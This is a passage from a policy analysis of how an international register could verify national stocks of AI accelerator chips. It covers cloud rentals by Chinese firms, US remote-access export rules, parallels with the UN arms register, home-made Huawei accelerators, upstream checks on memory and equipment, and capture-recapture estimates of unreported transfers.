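Utilization here means the share of the time that a chip is rented out. Suppose a provider reports that customers from C rented 15.12 million H100-hours over a 90-day quarter, which has 2,160 hours. If the provider keeps its chips rented 70 percent of the time, the calculation is:

15,120,000 ÷ (2,160 × 0.70) = 10,000 chips

| Assumed utilization | Equivalent number of H100s |
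|---|---|
| 100% | 7,000 |
| 70% | 10,000 |
| 50% | 14,000 |

At 100 percent, the result is the average number of chips that customers from C were renting at any time, which is the right figure for a total based on use. The 70 percent result is 3,000 chips higher. It estimates how many chips the provider needed to supply those hours, so it is the one to compare with the chips installed at the site.

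An average can also hide a burst of heavy use. The same 15.12 million hours could come from 7,000 chips running all quarter or 21,000 running for 30 days. Providers should report the largest number of chips a customer had at once, along with the hours.

The hours can help check a provider's own figures. If the provider has 10,000 H100s, it had 21.6 million chip-hours available that quarter, and customers from C account for 15.12 million of them. The provider might explain the remaining 6.48 million as idle time, repairs or its own work. But that is as much time as 3,000 chips running all quarter, so the provider could be hiding a large undeclared customer.

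Electricity use could help test the explanation, because busy chips draw much more power than idle ones. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe using power meters and other sensors to check whether declared computing adds up to the expected total. They warn that this approach still has unsolved technical problems.

### Chinese companies renting abroad

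In December 2025, the Chinese technology company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 accelerators, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Nvidia's published specifications give each B200 about 2.3 times the processing performance of an H100, so Tencent was renting the equivalent of roughly 34,000 H100s.

If the chips were in Japan and belonged to the Japanese provider, China could truthfully leave all 15,000 out of a declaration based on location or ownership. Japan could include them without mentioning Tencent. A report from the provider would add that a Chinese company was using them. If China also had to declare what its companies rented abroad, its declaration could be compared with the provider's report, much as an importer's report is compared with an exporter's.

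An analyst could not have worked out the number of chips from the payment alone. If the contract ran for three years, $1.2 billion works out at about $3 per accelerator-hour. An analyst who knew only the payment and the term, and guessed a price of $2 to $4 an hour, would estimate between 11,000 and 23,000 chips. A provider's report could also show how many accelerators Tencent used, whereas the contract gives only the number it reserved, much as an arms licence gives only what a company may ship.

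Tencent isn't unusual. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers. At least eleven Chinese entities linked to the state have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. Contracts that long should be fairly easy to report, because a provider could declare one when the customer signs it and then report any changes.

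The total is much less certain. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be increasing China's AI computing power by more than 60 percent. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites King's work and puts the rented amount at 670,000 H100-equivalents. If that is a 60 percent increase, it implies that China has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents without renting and about 1.8 million with it. The two publications aren't independent evidence, since the second relies on the first. King's figure also depends on an assumption about what share of the cloud Chinese customers rent, which reports from providers would replace with a count.

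The American government doesn't seem to have had such a count either. In August 2026, BIS was still mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Chinese AI model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice.

### Why renting was legal

Export controls traditionally apply to goods, software and technology sent abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A data center in Malaysia could therefore legally rent chips to a Chinese company that was not allowed to import them.

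In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud infrastructure providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and of anyone who owned at least a quarter of a customer. Their foreign resellers would have had to do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers training large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks, with details such as the expected amount of computation.

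The Biden administration left office without finalizing the proposal. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order that was the basis for the reports on AI training, but the identity checks were based on a separate order that he had signed in January 2021. Even if finalized, the proposal would have covered the Tencent deal only if the Japanese company was reselling an American provider's service.

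The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 focused on the location of chips. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), the rule capped most countries' imports at a total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Cloud providers vetted by the US government could build data centers in those countries without their chips counting toward the cap. For example, a country could have reached its limit of 50,000 H100s and still hosted another 30,000 owned by an American cloud company.

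The rule would also have required vetted providers to report regularly to BIS and limited how much of their computing power they could put in any one of the capped countries. Those limits depended on where a provider kept its chips, so even complete and accurate reports on them could have omitted who was renting the chips. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

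### Congress and the November 2026 rule

Lawmakers have tried to give BIS clearer authority over rentals. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items and penalize violations. It wouldn't create a reporting system itself, and BIS would have to decide which countries, items and customers to cover. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported on July 30 that the Senate had not yet voted. The firm thought Congress might add the bill to the annual defense act.

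The House and Senate versions differ on which services they cover. The Senate text covers only infrastructure as a service, according to IAPS, so a Chinese developer could avoid it by training a model on a managed platform instead of renting bare machines. IAPS recommends covering managed platforms too. The House text appears broad enough to include software as a service, which could give BIS power over access to American AI models as well as chips.

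Other lawmakers have proposed voluntary reports. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let providers tell the Commerce Department when they suspect that a foreign adversary is misusing their services, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). This could produce some useful tips, but a register couldn't use them to calculate a total, because providers would file nothing if they suspected no misuse or didn't want to lose a customer.

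BIS didn't wait for Congress. Under the November 2026 rule that also tightened the controls on foundries, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know that it will rent a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a B200 about 36,000, so:

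12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 759 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

The 15,000 B200s in the Tencent deal are about 45 times the threshold. But the threshold of 759 H100s is itself 47 times the 16-chip limit in the draft superintelligence treaty, so a data center could rent out many chips without needing a licence.

The rule also applies when a data center changes customers after it has received the chips. Operators that were already renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Providers must check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. BIS should therefore learn about many of the largest rentals from licence applications, but an application is likely to show what a provider plans to rent out rather than the hours customers later use.

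The Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't require a licence for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users, and this exemption may be hard to police. ByteDance, for example, runs some of the world's largest recommender systems and also trains language models. A provider that rents it bare-metal servers may have little besides the company's word to show which of the two the chips are used for.

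The January 2026 rule published in the Federal Register sets a related condition for providers inside China. Anyone who receives licensed H200s must screen remote users and keep out unauthorized ones, but this doesn't give BIS a regular count of who used the chips.

Neither the EU nor China appears to require the reports on foreign customers' accelerator-hours that a register would need. The EU's AI Act requires developers, not cloud providers, to notify the European Commission about the most computationally demanding general-purpose models. Larger data centers in the EU must also report their energy use and capacity each year, but not their customers' nationalities. Chinese law requires online services to verify their users' identities, so Chinese cloud companies should know their customers' names.

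| Measure | What it would reveal about cloud customers | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| US customer-identification proposal, 2024 | Foreign customers, their owners and some training runs | Apparently never finalized |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Mainly where vetted providers kept their chips | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Depends on later BIS regulations | Passed by the House; awaiting a Senate vote in late July 2026 |
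| Cloud Security Act | Misuse that providers suspect and choose to report | Introduced June 2026 |
| BIS remote-access rule | Large rentals to companies from China and certain other countries | In force since November 2026; open for comment |

### Keeping customers' plans confidential

A report on accelerator-hours can reveal a lot about a customer's business. If a developer's usage jumps from 2,000 chips to 20,000, a competitor could guess that it has started training a new model. Governments also have secrets to protect, since intelligence agencies and armed forces use cloud services. Harack and colleagues consider this tension between transparency and security the central political problem for some AI agreements.

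Providers could reduce the risk by reporting totals for each country instead of naming customers. As with import statistics, a published total would still expose a lone customer, such as Tencent if no other large Chinese company rented chips in Japan. In those cases, the register could publish only a range, such as 10,000 to 20,000 chips.

Totals would also make it harder to notice a customer that divides its work between providers. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of three unrelated providers. Each rental is below the American threshold of about 759, but the combined total is 2,100. An independent auditor could receive all three customer lists in confidence, match the names, and give the register only the combined figure. The auditor could also remove chips counted twice because of resale. Matching would be much less reliable if the customer used a different subsidiary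 each time, so providers would need to collect the parent company's name.

Reports could leave out small customers. Baker and colleagues limit their verification proposals to computing that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, which would exempt universities and most start-ups. A lower threshold would be safer if developers can train large models in many small pieces, but more customers would lose some privacy.

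### Whose law applies?

The November rule limits which customers a Malaysian company may serve in Malaysia because the company's chips depend on American technology. It applies even if the chips are a small part of a foreign-made system. Other governments may reasonably object, and their privacy or data laws may stop providers from giving customer records to American officials. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

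An international agreement could avoid much of this dispute by having each government collect reports from the providers on its own territory. Malaysia would then pass its totals to the register under Malaysian law, and the United States would do the same for data centers in Virginia. But the host government may want to protect the industry. The Carnegie Endowment expects the Southeast Asian data center market to exceed $30 billion by 2030, and a government that drove away Chinese customers could lose a good part of its share. A second report to the provider's home country would help when the provider is foreign, as with an American cloud company in Malaysia, but a local provider would still report only to the host government.

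### Customers who switch providers

Customers who dislike being reported could move to a provider that doesn't report. Voluntary schemes are especially vulnerable because providers that report would lose business to those that don't. Even under a mandatory system, customers could move to a provider in a country outside the agreement.

The secretive provider would still have to get its chips from somewhere, however. If suppliers' sales records show 20,000 accelerators going to a provider that files no reports, the register's staff could list all 20,000 as having unknown users. The suppliers' governments could also make reporting a condition of further sales. Providers would then have a strong reason to cooperate, since they need new chips every few years to stay competitive. The November rule already works somewhat like this, because operators that don't get a licence for their Chinese customers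 risk losing access to future shipments.

This pressure would have little effect on customers who own their data centers. If a Chinese company sets up a subsidiary in Malaysia, buys chips through it and uses them itself, there is no cloud provider to file a report. The register would have to rely on suppliers to check who owns the subsidiary, and on Malaysia to declare the chips on its territory.

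## Why supplier reports check importers but not producers

Foreign suppliers have records of the accelerators they sell to a country, but not of those the country makes and keeps. A chip register would need both for the equation that tests each state's declared stock:

closing stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − losses

Losses are chips that owners have scrapped or that no longer work. Suppose a state makes 400,000 accelerators in a year, declares only 250,000 of them, and is honest about everything else:

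| | True figure | Declared figure | Who abroad has a matching record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 200,000 | 200,000 | Nobody, for chips made at home |
| Production | +400,000 | +250,000 | Nobody |
| Imports | +100,000 | +100,000 | Exporting states and suppliers |
| Exports | −40,000 | −40,000 | Importing states |
| Losses | −10,000 | −10,000 | Nobody |
| Closing stock | 650,000 | 500,000 | |

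The state has hidden 150,000 accelerators, but its import and export entries all match its partners' reports, and its declared figures add up. Next year it will declare an opening stock of 500,000, the same as this year's declared closing stock, so the hidden chips will stay out of the accounts.

The state could get the same result by declaring all 400,000 chips and then claiming 160,000 losses instead of 10,000. There are five places to hide chips:

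hidden stock = hidden opening stock + hidden production + hidden imports − hidden exports + false losses

An importer that makes no chips has much less room to cheat than a producer, because it imported all its chips, including its opening stock, and suppliers can look up what they sold it. It can exaggerate its losses, but unless it buys from smugglers, its stock can't exceed what foreign companies have sold it, whereas a producer can add chips it made itself.

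Trading partners' reports miss only the output that a producer keeps. If the state above had exported 390,000 of its 400,000 new accelerators, its customers' import reports would have confirmed nearly all of its output. Taiwan is roughly in that position. China uses most of its chips at home, and no trading partner has a record of those.

### The same gap in the arms register

Governments set up the UN Register to record transfers and, according to Chalmers and Greene, expected to add weapons from national production later, but they never did. A government may report what its forces bought from domestic factories, but only as "background information". Only four of the roughly 40 states that had filed returns did so in their 2022 submissions, according to Holtom and colleagues. The practice used to be more common, at least among rich countries. In 1997, 23 of the OECD's 29 members gave figures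 for national procurement, military holdings or both.

Suppose two neighbors each add 100 tanks to their armies. One buys them abroad, so they appear in the seller's report and perhaps in the buyer's. The other builds its own and seems to have added none. A reader looking for a dangerous build-up would worry about only the importer.

Some international deals are left out of returns in the same way, because importers may count weapons assembled from imported kits as their own production. SIPRI found that the return for 2014 from India, then the world's largest arms importer, left out a substantial number of Russian-designed tanks and combat aircraft that Indian factories had assembled from kits or built under licence. India also gave no production figures, so these weapons appeared nowhere in its return. Wezeman found that governments were still generally leaving kits and licensed production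 out of their returns for 2017, even though other sources reported them widely.

Critics complain that states are expected to report the arms they import to the Register but can leave out those they buy from domestic producers. Paul Holtom and colleagues call this a "discriminatory element" and propose that states report domestic purchases in much the same way as imports and exports. Holtom has advised four of the UN expert groups that reviewed the Register, and every group has discussed the idea. He and his coauthors don't expect the change to bring in many more participants, but they argue that it would give a more accurate picture of how states arm themselves.

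States have resisted reporting domestic production partly to protect military secrets. An import figure usually covers one purchase, but several years of production figures could reveal most of the arsenal of a country that makes its own missiles. Wezeman found that even Britain and Japan, which are among the most open governments about arms, withheld the size of their missile stocks or details of what they had bought from domestic makers, on national security grounds.

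Bargaining over other weapons has also held up reform. In 1997 the expert group came close to agreeing on modest changes, such as counting smaller artillery and warships. Egypt would not accept them unless the Register also covered weapons of mass destruction, and South Africa and others wanted light weapons included. The experts could not agree on national production either, and recommended only that the UN publish the optional production figures alongside the transfers.

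The complaint about fairness is convincing, but the proposed remedy would not make production figures easier to check. If India reported building 100 tanks, no exporter's report could confirm or contradict that figure. Honest producers would have a further reason to resist, because they would give away real information while dishonest ones could declare whatever they liked. They would have the same reason to resist a chip register that simply added a line for production.

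### China's home-made accelerators

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the computing power available to Chinese companies by adding up four sources. Its estimate is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Foreign companies with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Chip designers and sellers |
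| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Sellers, up to the first buyer |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | None for the finished chip |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Cloud providers |

By these figures, Chinese companies supplied about half of the computing power located in China. Even perfect reports from Nvidia and AMD would not cover that half.

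The share is probably growing. Chinese companies supplied 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million accelerator cards shipped to customers in China in 2025, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Huawei accounted for about 812,000 of them and Alibaba's chip unit for 265,000. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026. These are much weaker than Nvidia's, with a combined computing power equal to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of what Nvidia is expected to ship this year.

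Several estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 are close to 800,000 chips, but they may not be independent. According to the notes on its chip sales data, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates to get its Huawei volumes, whereas its Amazon figures rest mainly on a disclosure by Amazon. ChinaTalk takes its Huawei numbers from Epoch AI. Estimates have also changed a lot. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, treated 800,000 chips for 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate, but IDC's later count was slightly higher.

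The 150,000 chips in the earlier example would be a tenth of Huawei's expected output for 2026. At the average performance of this year's Huawei chips, they would equal about 88,000 H100s. ChinaTalk's range for Chinese-made chips is 540,000 wide, so omitting them would be well within the margin of error.

A computing total published by the Chinese government would not be enough to establish how many chips the country has. A reader's comment under the ChinaTalk article cites a speech on a government website that put China's AI computing at 1,590,000 petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second) at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the speaker meant 16-bit operations, or about 800,000 if they meant 8-bit ones. A declaration would need to list chip models and quantities before anyone could begin to test it.

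### American chips that need not leave America

Discussions of this gap usually concern China, but the United States may soon have a similar one. Accelerators made in Taiwan cross at least one border before reaching an American data center. Production at TSMC's Arizona factories could remove that crossing. In July 2026, however, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reported that Nvidia chips made there were still flown to Taiwan for packaging. Tom's Hardware added that nobody made or packaged high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside an accelerator's processor, in the United States.

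For now, that detour through Taiwan provides a useful check on US declarations, because Taiwan can count both the bare chips arriving and the finished accelerators leaving. If 100,000 accelerators leave Taiwan for the United States and Washington declares only 60,000, Taiwan's records will show 40,000 more than the US declaration.

The detour may not last. *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a prepayment by Nvidia to expand advanced packaging and testing in Arizona. TSMC is also adding factories there, and President Trump was due to speak at the groundbreaking for another on December 4 (PBS News, *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion*, 2026). Once the whole process is in Arizona, only an accelerator's memory would have to come from abroad. The finished accelerator could travel by truck from the packaging plant to a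 server factory and then to a data center in Texas.

Even then, outsiders would have one source on American output that they lack for China. TSMC's head office in Taiwan would have records of how many chips its Arizona factories had made, whereas SMIC, the foundry that makes most of Huawei's newer chips, is itself Chinese. But American law could limit what TSMC disclosed about its American factories, and its records wouldn't cover chips that Intel made in its own factories.

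China would have good reason to raise this in negotiations. It is unlikely to open its foundries to inspectors if the United States offers only customs records, particularly when those records cover a shrinking share of American chips.

### Checking one stage upstream

A country can make its own accelerators and still depend on foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C, cited by Epoch AI, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The chip closely resembles the Indian kit tanks, because the finished product was Chinese but its main parts came from abroad. Foreign suppliers' records of those parts could therefore help check how many finished accelerators China had.

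High-bandwidth memory is the most useful part to count because each accelerator model needs a fixed number of stacks. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before American export controls took effect, and assumes that 80 percent went to Huawei. Its estimate of how many were left at the start of 2026 works like this:

| | Memory stacks |
|---|---|
| Huawei's share of the stockpile | 10,400,000 |
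| Used for 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with four stacks each | −1,500,000 |
| Used for 610,000 Ascend 910Cs, with eight stacks each | −6,100,000 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2,800,000 |

The calculation assumes that one accelerator in five fails during packaging and that its memory stacks are lost too. The remaining stacks would then be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. If only one in ten failed, Huawei would have had more stacks left and would waste fewer of them, so it could make 410,000 more. The difference is 130,000 chips, nearly as many as the state in the opening example hid.

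Memory makers' records could replace the estimate of the stockpile with a count, but the buyers they list might not be the real ones. According to TrendForce's description of a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Huawei may have bought much of its memory through shell companies. If so, a verifier would know how many stacks had gone to China but not which company had them.

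Stockpiles also break the link between this year's sales and this year's production. Epoch AI divides Huawei's expected output for 2026 by the source of its memory:

| Accelerators | Memory | Would foreign makers' 2026 sales to China show it? |
|---|---|---|
| 750,000 Ascend 950PRs | A slower type that Chinese factories can supply | No |
| 430,000 Ascend 910Cs | Stockpiled stacks and some smuggled in 2025 | No |
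| 240,000 Ascend 950DTs | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | No |
| 80,000 Ascend 950DTs | Stacks smuggled in 2026 | Probably not |

The memory makers could honestly report that they sold China no high-bandwidth memory in 2026 even if China made 1.5 million new accelerators. Older sales records would help account for the accelerators that use stockpiled memory, but about two-thirds of the 1.5 million could run on memory from Chinese suppliers. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative because it infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors.

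Chinese memory production is rising quickly. Epoch AI's model uses forecasts that CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, will expand from 5,000 wafers of high-bandwidth memory a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Huawei faces more competition for that memory as other Chinese chip designers grow. None of the memory will appear in a foreign company's sales records.

A producer can also change how much memory it puts in each chip. The Ascend 950DT comes in versions with 96 and 144 gigabytes. A supply of 14.4 million gigabytes is enough for 150,000 of the smaller version or 100,000 of the larger, so a state could declare 100,000 large chips, make 150,000 small ones and hide 50,000 of them. An inspector could discover this by opening a few of the declared machines, but the memory maker's records would not show it.

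Equipment makers' records are better for finding chip factories than for counting chips. China still depends on foreign lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers, and Epoch AI doubts that Chinese substitutes for the most advanced ones will be ready before 2030. A list of who bought these machines and where engineers serviced them would make a large chip factory hard to hide.

But foundries have far more capacity than Huawei's accelerators need. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, made what it called a conservative estimate that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, or 720,000 a year. Each Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 square millimeters, and roughly 140 of those fit on a wafer. If half the dies work and a fifth of the accelerators fail in packaging:

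140 × 0.5 ÷ 2 × 0.8 = 28 accelerators per wafer

150,000 ÷ 28 ≈ 5,400 wafers

That is less than 1 percent of SMIC's yearly capacity, and the foundry could easily report those wafers as phone chips. An equipment maker could not detect this even if it knew exactly which machines SMIC owned.

Domestic substitutes also weaken this check. The Decoder reports that Huawei is building its own factories, some of which are not subject to export controls, and has set up a toolmaker called SiCarrier. Foreign companies still sell China many of the tools used to package chips. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of such tools, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. The rise suggests expansion, but it doesn't show how many accelerators the tools will package, and some of Besi's competitors are private and publish no figures.

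### Counting at the factory

Some proposals for AI treaties don't deal with this gap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that even classified government programs will probably have obtained their chips through traceable channels. That is reasonable for a government that buys from Nvidia, but if the government's own foundry makes the chips, the only people who can trace them may work for companies that answer to that government.

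Another proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would give each advanced chip a unique identifier, possibly during production, and require producers, sellers and resellers to report every transfer. A missing number would then be a reason to investigate. But a producer that wanted to hide 150,000 chips could leave them unnumbered or number them in a separate, unreported series, leaving no gaps in the official one.

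Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. A sample drawn from the factory's own list can't include unlisted chips, so it would help to also sample chips in data centers and check whether they are on the list. This could reveal unlisted chips, but only in data centers the inspectors could visit.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* addresses the problem most directly, proposing inspectors and cameras inside chip factories, employee interviews, and inventory audits to check capacity and look for unauthorized production. Occasional visits would probably not be enough, since SMIC could make 5,400 wafers in about three days at full capacity. Continuous monitoring could work, but foundries closely guard their manufacturing methods and also make chips for customers who have nothing to do with AI.

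### Estimating what both sides left out

For goods that do cross a border, comparing the exporter's and importer's reports can sometimes give an estimate of how many transfers neither side reported. The method is called capture-recapture, and biologists use it to estimate animal populations. Suppose they catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 50 fish, of which 10 have marks. Since that is a fifth of the second catch, the 100 marked fish are probably about a fifth of all the fish, which gives an estimated total of 500.

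With arms reports, the exporters' entries are the first catch and the importers' entries are the second:

estimated total = exporters' entries × importers' entries ÷ matches

Wezeman's comparison of returns for 2017 found 81 export lines and 53 import lines that could be checked, with 20 matches. Because the matched transfers appear in both lists, the two lists contain 114 different transfers (81 + 53 − 20). The estimate is:

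81 × 53 ÷ 20 ≈ 215 transfers

This would mean that the exporter and the importer both left out about 101 transfers. Wezeman did not make this calculation, and it is only an illustration, because the data violate nearly every assumption behind the method. But some transfers do go unreported by both sides, such as the tanks that Russia and Belarus omitted.

The formula treats every mismatch as an omission, but many mismatches arise because two governments describe the same transfer differently. If some of the unmatched lines in the two lists were really the same transfers, the result would change dramatically:

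| Mismatched pairs that are really one transfer | True matches | Different transfers seen | Estimated total | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 114 | 215 | 101 |
| 15 | 35 | 99 | 123 | 24 |
| 30 | 50 | 84 | 86 | 2 |

So the same returns could produce an estimate of about 100 missing transfers or almost none. An analyst would have to reconcile the mismatches before using the formula. The formula also counts mistaken entries as real transfers. If an exporter reports aircraft that never left the factory, no importer can match the entry, and the estimate rises.

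Another assumption is that an exporter's decision to report a transfer tells us nothing about whether the importer will report it. In practice, both governments are likely to report a routine sale and to keep quiet about a sensitive one. Take 200 transfers, of which 100 are routine and 100 sensitive. Each government reports 80 percent of the routine ones and 10 percent of the sensitive ones, without consulting the other. On average, each side reports 90 transfers and 65 of them match:

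90 × 90 ÷ 65 ≈ 125 transfers

The two lists contain 115 different transfers, so the estimate suggests that only 10 are missing, when 85 are. The two governments did not collude, but they had similar reasons for secrecy.

Errors can also make the estimate too high. A rule like the Czech one, which leaves out imports from other EU members, removes matches but not the exporters' entries, so the formula would suggest many hidden transfers even if every transfer had been reported by at least one side.

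Collusion has a simpler effect. Suppose two governments agree to hide some shipments and report the rest independently. There are 800 shipments that they haven't agreed to hide. The exporter reports 90 percent of these, or 720, and the importer reports 80 percent, or 640. The expected number of matches is 576, because 80 percent of the exporter's 720 also appear in the importer's report:

720 × 640 ÷ 576 = 800

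The estimate is correct for the shipments that the governments were willing to report, but it is 800 whether they agreed to hide none or 10,000. If N is the number of shipments they haven't agreed to hide, and p and q are the shares that the exporter and importer report, the general form is:

(p × N) × (q × N) ÷ (p × q × N) = N

The equation doesn't include the number of shipments that the exporter and importer agree to hide, so better reporting of other shipments can't reveal it. The result is even more misleading if the importer copies the exporter's return, because both sides then report the same 720 shipments and the formula gives a total of 720, as if nobody had left anything out.

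The estimate also misses accelerators that a state makes and keeps, even if nobody colludes. A sale from a Chinese foundry to a Chinese data center has no foreign exporter or importer, so it can't appear in either list. The state could compare separate reports from its chipmakers and data centers to catch honest mistakes, but a government that wanted to hide 150,000 chips could tell both to leave them out.

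Statisticians sometimes add a third list to estimate how closely the first two depend on each other. For chips, foreign memory makers might provide this list, or analysts could build it from satellite images and whistleblowers' reports. It would help only if the hidden chips had some chance of appearing on it. A chip with Samsung memory might appear through Samsung's sales records, but a chip with Chinese memory would appear only if someone noticed the data center or talked about the factory.
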